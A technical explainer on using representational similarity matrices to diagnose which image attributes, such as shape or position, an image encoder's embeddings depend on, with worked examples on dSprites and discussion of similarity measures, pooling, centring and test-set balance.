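# Using representational similarity matrices to diagnose which image attributes an encoder's embeddings depend on

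## What a sorted similarity matrix shows

A representational similarity matrix (RSM) is a square table that compares how a neural network, or a region of the brain, responds to different images. Each image has one row and one column, and each cell holds the similarity between the responses to two images. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use RSMs to find out which image properties the responses vary with. They pick a property they know for every image, such as the shape of the object in it, sort the rows and columns by that property, and look for a pattern.

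### Encoders, embeddings and cosines

A network that classifies images consists of an encoder and a readout. The encoder maps each image to a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the image's embedding. The readout is the layer or classifier that turns the embedding into an output, such as the label "heart". *Un/Self-supervised learning methods*, a Neuromatch Academy tutorial by Ghosh, Gillon and colleagues, uses a small network of this kind. Its encoder has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers, and outputs 84 numbers per image. One further layer uses these numbers to predict an attribute, which is any labelled property of the image, such as shape, size or horizontal position.

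None of the 84 numbers comes with a meaning attached. Researchers usually treat even the order of a layer's neurons as arbitrary, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Relations between embeddings are easier to work with than single entries, and a common measure of the relation between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

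cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every entry of an embedding doubles its length without changing the angle, so the cosine stays the same.

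The entry in row i, column j of an RSM is the cosine between the encoder's embeddings of images i and j. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal is all ones because each embedding's cosine with itself is one. An RSM of n images therefore has n(n - 1)/2 informative entries.

### Four images worked by hand

Suppose that a test set holds four images, a square on the left, a square on the right, a heart on the left and a heart on the right, and that an encoder gives each of them two numbers:

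| Image | Embedding |
|---|---|
| square, left | (2, 1) |
| square, right | (2, -1) |
| heart, left | (-2, 1) |
| heart, right | (-2, -1) |

The sign of the first number in each vector indicates shape, and the sign of the second indicates position. All four vectors have length √5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 5. For the two squares, the dot product is 2 × 2 + 1 × (-1) = 3, and the cosine is 0.6. For the square and heart that are both on the left, the dot product is 2 × (-2) + 1 × 1 = -3, and the cosine is -0.6. The square on the left and the heart on the right share neither attribute, and their dot product is -5 and their cosine -1. The remaining pairs repeat these values.

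With the images in order of shape, the matrix looks like this:

| | square, left | square, right | heart, left | heart, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **square, left** | 1 | 0.6 | -0.6 | -1 |
| **square, right** | 0.6 | 1 | -1 | -0.6 |
| **heart, left** | -0.6 | -1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **heart, right** | -1 | -0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

There are two blocks of positive numbers along the diagonal, one for squares and one for hearts, and everything outside them is negative. Now the same images in order of position:

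| | square, left | heart, left | square, right | heart, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **square, left** | 1 | -0.6 | 0.6 | -1 |
| **heart, left** | -0.6 | 1 | -1 | 0.6 |
| **square, right** | 0.6 | -1 | 1 | -0.6 |
| **heart, right** | -1 | 0.6 | -0.6 | 1 |

The blocks are gone, and positive and negative cells alternate in a checkerboard. Both tables hold the same sixteen similarities, because sorting only reorders the rows and columns together and adds no information about the encoder. The checkerboard is the same shape pattern, broken up because squares and hearts alternate within each position. With hundreds of images and the shapes in random order within each position, the pattern would look like speckle.

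The cosine in every cell is 0.8s + 0.2p, where s is 1 if the two images share a shape and -1 if they do not, and p is defined the same way for position. The weights are the squares of the embedding's two entries, 4 and 1, divided by its squared length, 5. Changing the shape of one image in a pair therefore moves the cosine by 1.6, and changing its position moves it by 0.4. Position accounts for the difference between 1 and 0.6 inside each block of the first table, but someone glancing at a colour plot would see shape and probably nothing else. If the encoder had given the larger number to position, the blocks would instead appear in the table sorted by position.

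### From brain recordings to networks

The method comes from neuroscience, where the standard table holds differences instead of similarities. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. A model has units and a recording has neurons or voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures), but nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron or voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording techniques. The paper's solution was to compare systems using a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of how different each pair of activity patterns is within one system. The rows and columns of every table stand for the same images, so tables from different systems can be compared cell by cell.

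An RDM records dissimilarity where an RSM records similarity. Each entry is usually 1 minus the Pearson correlation of two images' embeddings, so the diagonal holds zeros instead of ones, and blocks of similar images have low values. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) points out that Pearson correlation is a centred version of cosine similarity. It is the cosine of the two vectors after each vector's mean is subtracted from its entries, so the two measures are equal when the entries of every vector already average zero.

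Researchers analysed minds through patterns of similarity before 2008. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to psychologists who inferred the layout of mental representations from behaviour, and to the hypothesis that relations among representations mirror relations among the things they represent ("second-order isomorphism"). The 2008 work added a common framework for brains, behaviour and models.

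Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people. They recorded from 674 single neurons in the monkeys and measured 316 voxels in each person, all in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Each species yielded one representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). By reading either matrix on its own against the pictures' known labels, they could see that animate objects differed strongly from inanimate ones and that faces, human and animal, differed little from one another.

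The matrices of the two species also looked alike, but the broad categories alone might have produced the resemblance. The researchers thought they could not tell by eye whether the finer differences within a category matched too, so they compared the two sets of dissimilarities numerically (92 images make 4,186 pairs) and found that the within-category differences did match. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is most usefully defined as this comparison of two systems through their matrices. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the standard procedure, which is to correlate the corresponding entries, often by rank, and then shuffle the image labels many times to see how large a correlation chance alone would produce.

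The comparison works for networks for the same reason that it works for brains. Rotating a set of embeddings changes the numbers in them but preserves the angles between them, so two encoders can have identical similarity matrices even if their embeddings have no values in common. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) applied the cosine version directly to networks. It computed an RSM from firing rates in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, averaged it over ten recording sessions and used the result as a target while training a convolutional network. By 2024, according to *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024), RSM-based measures had received more attention than any other family of methods for comparing networks' representations. RSMs can also be compared without correlating their entries. *Words That Make Language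 Models Perceive* (2025) finds each item's k nearest neighbours in the cosine matrices of a language model and an encoder for sensory data, then computes the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share.

A high score in such a comparison shows that two systems group images in a similar way, but not which attribute they group them by. Sorting one matrix addresses that question more directly, and it needs only labels for the images, not a second system. For example, *EEG-based Visual Retrieval and Reconstruction* (2026) sorts 200 test concepts into animals, food, vehicles, tools and a remainder, and finds blocks along the diagonal. The matrix is a hybrid whose entries are cosines between features from scalp EEG recordings and features from the corresponding images, and the paper calls the procedure RSA although it examines only one matrix. The paper takes the blocks as a sign that the features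 capture meaning beyond colour, contrast and texture. The sorting alone doesn't establish this, because animals and vehicles also differ in colour and texture, and an encoder that registered only texture might produce blocks too.

### A dataset in which attributes vary separately

The 92 images in the 2008 study raise the same difficulty. Kriegeskorte and colleagues acknowledge that the human faces may have clustered because they share a shape and colour, though animal faces that look very different fell into the same cluster. It is hard to get beyond this kind of argument with photographs, but easier with images that a program generates to specification.

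Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, published a collection of this sort, in which every image shows one white shape on a black ground, 64 pixels by 64. Five attributes vary:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) |
| Scale | 6, from 0.5 to 1 |
| Orientation | 40, around the full circle |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Matthey and colleagues made the set to test whether methods that learn without labels can recover the separate factors behind an image. The set is useful for reading similarity matrices mainly because its attributes are independent of one another. Each shape appears at each horizontal position in exactly 7,680 images, so shape does not predict position. If sorting the full set by shape produces blocks, a link between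 shape and position in the test images cannot be the cause.

An RSM of the full set would have about 544 billion cells, so in practice people use a sample. Ghosh and colleagues use 20,000 of the images and hold back 4,000 for testing, and the RSM of the test images has 16 million cells. For an encoder trained to classify shape, this matrix has clear blocks when the images are sorted by shape and much less structure when they are sorted by the other attributes. In a sample, the attributes are only approximately independent unless someone chooses the images to keep them independent.

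### Organised, decodable, relied on

Saying that a network "uses" shape can mean at least three different things, and the four-image example is enough to distinguish them. Seeing blocks for shape in the matrix is therefore not enough to conclude that the network "uses" shape in every sense.

A sorted matrix gives evidence about whether an attribute organises the similarities, meaning that images that share its value tend to have more similar embeddings than images that do not. Shape does this in the example, because every pair with the same shape has a cosine of 0.6 or more and every pair with different shapes has a cosine of -0.6 or less.

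An attribute is decodable if a separately trained classifier can recover its value from the embeddings. In the example, position is perfectly decodable because the sign of the second number determines it, even though sorting by position produces no blocks. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten hypothetical arrangements of points to argue that two classes can be distinguishable under many different geometries. In one, all the items form a single cluster with no gap between the two classes, but a straight line still separates them. The absence of blocks is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings lack the information.

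Reliance is the extent to which the network's output changes when one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed. It depends on the readout, which an RSM of embeddings doesn't include. For example, a shape readout could use the sign of the first number in each of the four embeddings, and a position readout the sign of the second. The RSM is the same for both, but moving the square from left to right flips only the position readout's output. Klabunde and colleagues note more generally that representations that seem similar can still lead to different outputs.

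Neuroscientists' use of "represent" combines some of these ideas, partly by design. For van den Bosch and colleagues, saying that activity represents something implies that the system uses the activity in a computation, or at least that the activity provides information about that thing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires both that the content can be reliably decoded from the activity and that intervening on the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. The second condition is close to reliance, but it involves changing the activity inside the system, whereas reliance concerns a change to an attribute of the image.

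If the output changes when only the position in the image changes, the embedding must have changed too, because the readout receives nothing else. Reliance on position therefore requires some trace of position in the embeddings, however faint. But a readout can ignore shape even when the matrix shows a strong block pattern for shape. Testing whether it does requires changing the shape in the image, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes.

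## Choosing the images, the layer and the similarity measure

Before computing a similarity matrix, a researcher has to decide which images to use, which layer of the encoder to read, how to turn that layer's output into one vector per image, and how to compare two vectors. Any of these decisions can add or remove patterns in the matrix, even though the encoder stays the same.

### Held-out, balanced images

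The test images should be ones the encoder was not trained on. A network can fit the labels of its training images in ways that do not carry over to new images, so blocks in the similarity matrix for those training images may reflect only that fit. For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the pixels of 16,000 dSprites images. It identified the shape correctly in 51.81% of those images but in only 39.55% of the 4,000 held-out images, where guessing would get 33.33%.

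Held-out images can still give misleading results if their attributes are correlated. Splitting a biased collection at random leaves the same bias in both parts. A balanced test set, in which the attributes are statistically independent, avoids this problem.

Suppose an encoder represents only shape, so two images have a cosine similarity of 1 if they show the same shape and 0 if they don't. The test set contains equal numbers of squares, ellipses and hearts. Each shape has a probability of 0.8 of appearing in one third of the image (left for squares, middle for ellipses, right for hearts) and 0.1 of appearing in each of the other two. Of the images with a shape in the left third, 80% therefore show squares, 10% ellipses and 10% hearts.

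Two images from the same third share a shape with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

and two images from different thirds with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17

These probabilities are also the mean cosines, since every pair with the same shape has a cosine of 1 and every other pair has a cosine of 0. The contrast of an attribute is the mean similarity of pairs that share its value minus the mean similarity of pairs that do not. Position has a contrast of 0.66 - 0.17 = 0.49 here, and a matrix sorted by position would show three obvious blocks, although the embeddings contain no information about position beyond what shape predicts.

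If m is the probability of the matching third and q the probability of each other third, the spurious contrast is (m - q)². Mild imbalance is fairly harmless because the difference is squared. At m = 0.4, compared with one third under perfect balance, the contrast is only 0.01. It rises to 0.16 at m = 0.6 and 0.72 at m = 0.9. At m = 1, sorting by shape and sorting by position give the same blocks, so no analysis of that matrix can separate the two attributes.

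Discarding images can restore the balance. With 300 images and m = 0.8, keeping ten of each shape in each third leaves 90 images and reduces the number of pairs from 44,850 to 4,005. Another option is to keep all the images but compare only pairs with the same shape. In the example, these pairs have a cosine of 1 whether or not they share a third, so the contrast for position disappears.

A random sample from a collection with independent attributes needs no such correction. The sample will be slightly imbalanced by chance, but for the shape-only encoder the resulting contrast for position has a standard deviation of about one divided by the square root of the number of pairs, or about 0.001 for 1,000 images.

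Unlike the test images, the training images can be as biased as the question requires. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) sampled dSprites training sets in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, to varying degrees. They tested every network on images in which position was unrelated to shape, and computed an RSM from 1,000 of these. Any position bands in such a matrix therefore cannot come from a correlation between position and shape in the test images.

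### Raw pixels and untrained encoders

Position bands could still appear for reasons that have little to do with learning, because shapes at nearby positions share pixels. To see how much structure the images already have, a researcher can treat the pixels as the embedding and compute an RSM from them. A dSprites image gives a vector of 4,096 zeros and ones, and the cosine of two of these vectors is the number of white pixels the images share divided by the square root of the product of their white-pixel counts.

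An upright square 20 pixels wide has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with an identical square shifted sideways by 10 pixels, and 0 with a square it does not overlap. Its similarity with a square half as wide, centred on the same point, is also 0.5 (100 shared pixels divided by the square root of 400 × 100). The pixel matrix therefore mixes position and size with shape, and it will show some position structure regardless of the encoder. If the encoder's matrix shows a similar amount, the encoder may only have preserved the overlap between the images. Shape blocks that appear in the encoder's matrix but not in the pixel matrix come from the encoder.

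Structure in a similarity matrix need not come from training. Convolution and pooling process images systematically even when the weights are random. For instance, a convolutional layer responds to a shifted shape with a shifted pattern whatever its filters are. An untrained encoder with the same architecture shows how much structure this processing creates by itself. Ghosh and colleagues use one to check whether the patterns from their trained encoder are trivial.

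The untrained encoder also has to be comparable to the trained one in how it normalises its activations. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit to have mean zero and variance one. It uses the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards, but an untrained network has no meaningful stored averages. The classifier-training code of Ghosh and colleagues therefore leaves an untrained encoder in training mode while it fits the classifier. If a researcher overlooked this when computing similarity matrices, the two encoders' matrices could differ because only the trained encoder had properly centred its embeddings.

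Comparing the encoder with one trained on different data can help show which feature of the training data created a pattern, which comparisons with pixels or untrained encoders can't do. The tutorial's code can remove images so that shape and horizontal position become correlated, and it has a control option that removes the same number of images at random. The control encoder is therefore trained on as many images as the biased one, but without the added correlation.

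### Which layer to read

The safest default is to compute the matrix from the vector that the readout receives, because it contains all the information available to the readout. Ghosh et al. and O'Mahony et al. both use the last fully connected layer before the classifier. If the matrix comes from an earlier layer, later layers may amplify or remove the attributes that organise it.

Researchers who try many layers and report the one with the clearest pattern will overstate that pattern, because the layer stands out partly by chance. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) therefore splits each evaluation dataset into two sets of different images, one for choosing the layer and one for reporting the result.

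The order of the rows can cause a similar problem, because sorting a matrix by its own entries tends to produce blocks even in noise. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) compares neurons instead of images and orders them by response similarity, so it determines the order from seven of each neuron's most-activating images and computes the matrices from eight others. Sorting by a known attribute doesn't have this problem, because the labels don't depend on the similarities.

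### Flattening or pooling

A convolutional layer outputs a feature map for each image. The map has several channels, each of which responds to some kind of pattern and has one number for every location on a grid. To compute the cosine similarity between two images, the researcher has to turn each map into a single vector. They can flatten the map, which puts all its numbers in one list, or use global average pooling, which keeps only each channel's average over all locations.

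A single detector might fire at the first of four locations for one image and at the third for another. The flattened maps are then (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0. After average pooling, both images have the value 0.25, so their cosine similarity is 1.

With a few more channels, the choice can change which attribute seems to organise the matrix. Suppose that a layer has a detector for squares, a detector for hearts and a detector that fires for any shape, and that each has a left and a right location. The cosines for squares and hearts on the left and right are:

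| Pair of images | Flattened | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different side | 0 | 1 |
| Different shape, same side | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different shape, different side | 0 | 0.5 |

The flattened maps produce a similarity matrix with blocks for position, since two different images have a positive cosine only if their shapes are on the same side. Pooling the same activations produces blocks for shape, regardless of side.

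The best guide to handling a layer's spatial locations is what the network does with them next. The small encoder of Ghosh and colleagues flattens 16 channels of 13 by 13 locations into 2,704 numbers before its fully connected layers, so those layers can distinguish a shape on the left from the same shape on the right. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, averages over locations before its classifier. The tutorial's code for ResNet-18 stops just before that averaging step, and its function for computing RSMs flattens the output. The resulting matrix could show strong position structure that averaging mostly removes before the classifier.

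Vision transformers raise a similar issue because they divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each one. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) averages the patch vectors at every layer when it compares pretrained transformers with human visual cortex on 1,000 images. Averaging discards which patch each vector came from, but the average may still contain information about position, because transformers usually add information about each patch's location to its vector.

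### Matching locations between images

*Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* proposes a way to ignore location without averaging. It treats a feature map as a set of vectors, one for each location, with one entry per channel. If v(i, s) is the vector of image i at location s, the ordinary dot product of two flattened maps is

K(i, j) = Σₛ v(i, s) · v(j, s)

This compares each location only with the same location in the other image. The paper instead searches for the one-to-one pairing of locations that maximizes the sum of dot products, rearranges the second image's vectors to match, and then computes the similarity. Williams and colleagues had earlier searched for the best shift of the whole map. An unrestricted pairing can also handle rotation, mirroring and objects that move independently.

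One test used pairs of overlapping crops from the same picture that shared about two thirds of their pixels. In a trained ResNet-18, the ordinary matrix showed low similarity between the two crops at almost every layer, with a slight rise only at the last. The matched version showed high similarity at every layer.

The paper also used the similarities to search for images. For each of 2,000 video frames, it retrieved the most similar of 5,000 others, excluding frames from the same video, and scored how well the objects in the two frames agreed (the F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results for cosine similarity were:

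| Encoder | Same locations | Matched locations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| CLIP | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.827 | 0.876 |

CLIPSeg and SAM gained the most. They are built to outline objects in an image, so their outputs have to preserve location. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the score was the overlap between the sets of object classes, the gains were much smaller, from 0.662 to 0.694 for CLIPSeg and from 0.689 to 0.700 for DINOv2-Giant. Most of those images contain many of the same classes anyway.

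*Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* also compared similarity with network output, which bears more closely on what a network uses. For seven image classifiers, it correlated the similarity of two images in the last hidden layer with the divergence between their predicted class probabilities. A similarity measure that tracks the output should give a strongly negative correlation. With matching, the correlation for cosine similarity strengthened from -0.276 to -0.326 in ResNet-18 and from -0.192 to -0.276 in ResNet-101, but weakened from -0.134 to -0.098 in ConvNeXt V2. Even at -0.326, the similarities account for only about a tenth of the variation in output divergence.

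Matching is also slow. For maps with 64 by 64 locations, the fastest exact algorithm in the paper took 1.52 seconds per pair on one processor core, or almost nine days for the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 images. An approximation that matches smaller groups of vectors took 43 milliseconds per pair, or about six hours for all the pairs. It reached 93% of the best possible similarity, compared with 58% when comparing the same locations.

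The paper acknowledges that it did not compare its method with the single global vector that image-search systems normally use. This is a serious gap, because global average pooling also ignores the order of locations and takes almost no computation. Matching can distinguish some images that pooling cannot. Suppose that one image has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) at its two locations and another has (0.5, 0.5) at both. Their averages are identical, so pooling gives a cosine of 1, while any pairing of the locations gives 0.71. The published results don't show how often this difference matters in practice. The 2025 comparison of transformers with visual cortex still used average pooling.

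A more basic objection to using the measure to diagnose position is that it ignores location by design, because the paper claims that the location of objects does not influence image classifiers. Someone investigating a possible position shortcut is testing whether that claim holds for a particular network. It did not hold for the networks of O'Mahony and colleagues, which classified shapes by position after training on strongly biased data. In such an investigation, the matched matrix is most useful alongside the ordinary one, because the difference between them shows how much of the similarity depends on objects being in the same place.

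### What each measure discards

Once every image has a vector, there are at least five common ways to compare two of them:

| Measure | Calculation | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | u · v | Neither lengths nor angles |
| Cosine | Dot product divided by both lengths | The length of each embedding |
| Pearson correlation | Subtract from each embedding the average of its own entries, then take the cosine | The length and the average level of each embedding |
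| Centred cosine | Subtract the mean embedding of the test set, then take the cosine | Whatever all embeddings have in common, and each one's distance from the mean |
| Euclidean distance | Length of u - v | Whatever all embeddings have in common |

The word "centred" can refer to two different subtractions. The "centered" option in Ghosh and colleagues' code subtracts each image's average across units, which turns cosine into Pearson correlation. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* subtracts each unit's average across images. Below, "centred cosine" means cosine computed after subtracting each unit's average across images.

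The four-image example shows how much the difference can matter. The embeddings were (2, ±1) for the squares and (-2, ±1) for the hearts. Their mean is zero, so centring across images changes nothing. Pearson correlation instead subtracts the mean of each embedding's own entries, which turns (2, 1) into (0.5, -0.5) and (2, -1) into (1.5, -1.5). These point in the same direction, so pairs with the same shape have a similarity of exactly 1, all others have -1, and the similarities no longer depend on position. Pearson correlation always ignores the direction of the embedding space in which all entries increase equally. This removes one of two dimensions here but only one of 84 in the tutorial's encoder, so the loss will usually be small unless an attribute changes the overall level of activity.

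Researchers have not settled on a standard similarity measure. In 2026, *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* used cosine similarity for the RSMs of DreamSim, a model of perceived image similarity, while *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* used one minus the Pearson correlation.

Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, and whether that matters depends on what length reflects in a given encoder. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied encoders trained without labels to make the embeddings of two altered copies of an image point the same way. Each training step pushes an embedding at right angles to its current direction, which can only make it longer, so embeddings of common kinds of images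 grow the most because they receive the most pushes. When Draganov and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 photographs, new CIFAR-10 photographs had slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other classes, had much shorter ones.

In these encoders, an embedding's length indicates how familiar the image is, and an RSM of cosine similarities ignores length. This usually helps when the question is about shape or position, because a dot-product matrix would have pale rows and columns for every unfamiliar image. However, an attribute could strongly affect the embeddings' length without changing the cosines.

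If all embeddings have the same length r, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance hardly matters, because the squared distance is 2r²(1 - cosine) and both measures rank the pairs identically. If the lengths differ, the measures can disagree, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* included a radial basis function, a similarity that falls off with Euclidean distance, in its comparison with classifier outputs. On a larger sample of 20,000 images and without matching, the radial basis function had a weaker linear correlation with output divergence than cosine did in ResNet-18 (-0.174 against -0.279), but a much stronger rank correlation (-0.435 against -0.231). In ResNet-50, both correlations for the radial basis function had the wrong sign.

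### Offsets and centring

Cosine measures angles from the origin, so it is sensitive to anything that moves all the embeddings away from the origin together. Add a third number, 10, to each of the four embeddings. The new number is the same for every image and says nothing about shape or position. Every embedding now has a squared length of 105, and every dot product between embeddings has grown by 100:

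| Pair | Original cosine | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different position | 0.6 | 103/105 = 0.981 |
| Different shape, same position | -0.6 | 97/105 = 0.924 |
| Nothing in common | -1 | 95/105 = 0.905 |

All the cosines now lie between 0.905 and 1. The pairs are still in the same order, but the differences between them are 21 times smaller, and the contrast for shape has dropped from 1.4 to 0.067. On a colour scale from -1 to 1, like the one in the tutorial's plots, the matrix would look uniform.

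Centring fixes this, because the mean of the four new embeddings is (0, 0, 10) and subtracting it restores the original values. The offset doesn't affect Euclidean distances. Pearson correlation doesn't help, because the offset is in one unit rather than equal across all units. The square on the left and the heart on the right share neither attribute, yet their correlation is 0.98.

Offsets are common because many layers end in a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine, and even unrelated ones usually have a clearly positive one. If the entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and then rectified, the expected cosine of two long vectors is about 0.32. If they are instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is 0.75. High values throughout the matrix may therefore show only that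 the activations are non-negative.

The encoder of Ghosh and colleagues mostly avoids this because batch normalisation follows its last rectifier and gives each of the 84 units a mean close to zero. The ResNet-18 code in the same tutorial takes its features directly from a rectifier. A researcher who used both encoders without centring their features might conclude that ResNet-18 represents all images as alike, when the difference comes from the final processing step.

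Centring also makes each cosine depend on the whole test set, because every image contributes to the mean. If most of the test images show squares, the mean lies near their embeddings, and small differences among squares look large. This is another reason to balance the test set.

Centring also shifts the neutral cosine below zero. When n centred embeddings have equal lengths, the cosines between different images average -1/(n - 1). In the four-image example that is -1/3, so a cosine of 0 is above average. With 1,000 images the average is about -0.001, and the shift is negligible.

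### Dominant dimensions

Subtracting the mean removes a dimension's constant part but leaves its variation, and a few dimensions with very large variation can determine most of the matrix. Suppose the third number were 10 for half of the images of each kind and -10 for the other half, depending on an irrelevant attribute such as brightness. The squares of the three numbers are 4, 1 and 100, so brightness would contribute 100/105 of the cosine, shape 4/105 and position 1/105. The matrix would show strong blocks when sorted by brightness but something like speckle when sorted by shape, even though a readout could still recover the shape perfectly from the first number.

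The variance of real embeddings can be this uneven. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) reports that the embeddings of a small network trained on handwritten digits had variances between about 0.015 and 36.6 along their main axes, a ratio of more than 2,000.

One remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation. A stronger one is whitening, which rotates and rescales the embeddings so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Whitening requires many more images than dimensions. With n images in a space of n - 1 or more dimensions, it can erase any pattern by giving every pair of different images the same cosine similarity, exactly -1/(n - 1).

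Both remedies also discard information that the researcher may want. In the original four-image example, shape has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1. After whitening, the embeddings are (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1). Images that share either attribute now have a cosine of 0, so the shape blocks disappear and the similarities no longer show which attribute takes up more of the embedding space.

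### Are the cosines arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, argue that for some models the original scale of each dimension has no meaning. They study models that take the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding to predict whether the user will choose the item. Multiplying one dimension by 5 in all user embeddings and dividing it by 5 in all item embeddings leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

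The penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small determines whether it settles on a particular scale. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which one valid solution has a cosine of zero between every pair of different items. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines measure similarity well.

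Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and sorted the matrix of cosine similarities between items by cluster. Three rescalings of the same trained model made identical predictions but gave matrices that looked very different.

The argument carries over to an encoder with a linear readout. In the four-image example, halving the first number of each embedding and doubling the second turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The outputs stay the same if the readout doubles its weight on the first number and halves its weight on the second. But shape's contribution to the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and position's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs for every image while one's similarity matrix has shape blocks and the other's has position blocks.

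Cain did this to trained networks, inserting an invertible linear map after the last hidden layer and its inverse into the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in the digits network and 0.05 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A more distorting map, which stretched the most stretched direction 20 times as much as the least, raised the average change in the CIFAR-10 network to 0.08 and gave more than a third of the images a different nearest neighbour.

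Average changes of 0.05 to 0.13 would not hide a contrast of 0.49, though they could create or hide a faint band. The experiment shows only that such distortions are possible, because Cain chose the maps and training might never produce anything similar. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

More recently, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) suggests that this freedom exists in a wide class of networks, including several supervised classifiers. In these networks, different pairs of embeddings and readout weights can give the same output probabilities. If there are more labels than embedding dimensions and the embeddings and weights are varied enough, the outputs determine the embeddings up to a linear map. A shape classifier with three outputs and 84 embedding dimensions has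 far too few labels to meet this condition. Its linear readout responds to at most three directions in the embedding space, so the outputs do not constrain the others.

Bouhsine (2026) replies most directly to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepting their mathematics but blaming the training objective instead of the cosine. Bouhsine argues that if training itself scales every embedding to length one, dimensions can't be rescaled freely, because rescaling one would break that constraint. Scaling the embeddings after training doesn't help, since the optimiser has already settled on an arbitrary scale.

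The four-image example is a special case that Bouhsine's proof mistakenly doesn't cover. Halving the first number and doubling the second changes the cosines but not the length of any of the four embeddings. Such exceptions need unusually symmetrical embeddings, and contrastive methods such as SimCLR have a better safeguard. They train an encoder to give altered copies of the same image a high cosine and different images a low one. Their loss is computed from the cosines, so an encoder with different cosines would generally have a different loss.

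The similarity measure also strongly affects whether contrastive training works. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), training scored 65.98 with normalised cosine, 10.63 with Euclidean distance and 0.43 with the plain dot product.

Cosine similarity is easiest to justify for contrastive encoders, if the researcher uses the same vector that went into the loss. Many of these systems compute the loss after an extra projection layer that users later remove, and this justification doesn't apply to embeddings taken before that layer. The SimCLR encoder of Ghosh and colleagues has no such layer.

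Bouhsine's defence does not cover an encoder trained with labels to classify shape. Bouhsine lists deep networks with batch normalisation and weight decay among the cases where the concern is justified, because each sets a scale in its own way. In the tutorial's encoder, batch normalisation gives every unit a variance of about one, so no single unit can dominate. An attribute's weight in the cosine then depends largely on how many units vary with it, which makes the weight well defined but not obviously right.

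*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that cosine similarity often tracks similarity of meaning in language models. It attributes this to gradient descent, which often leads to a geometry in which ordinary angles are informative, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Whether this also holds for a small network trained on dSprites would need to be tested.

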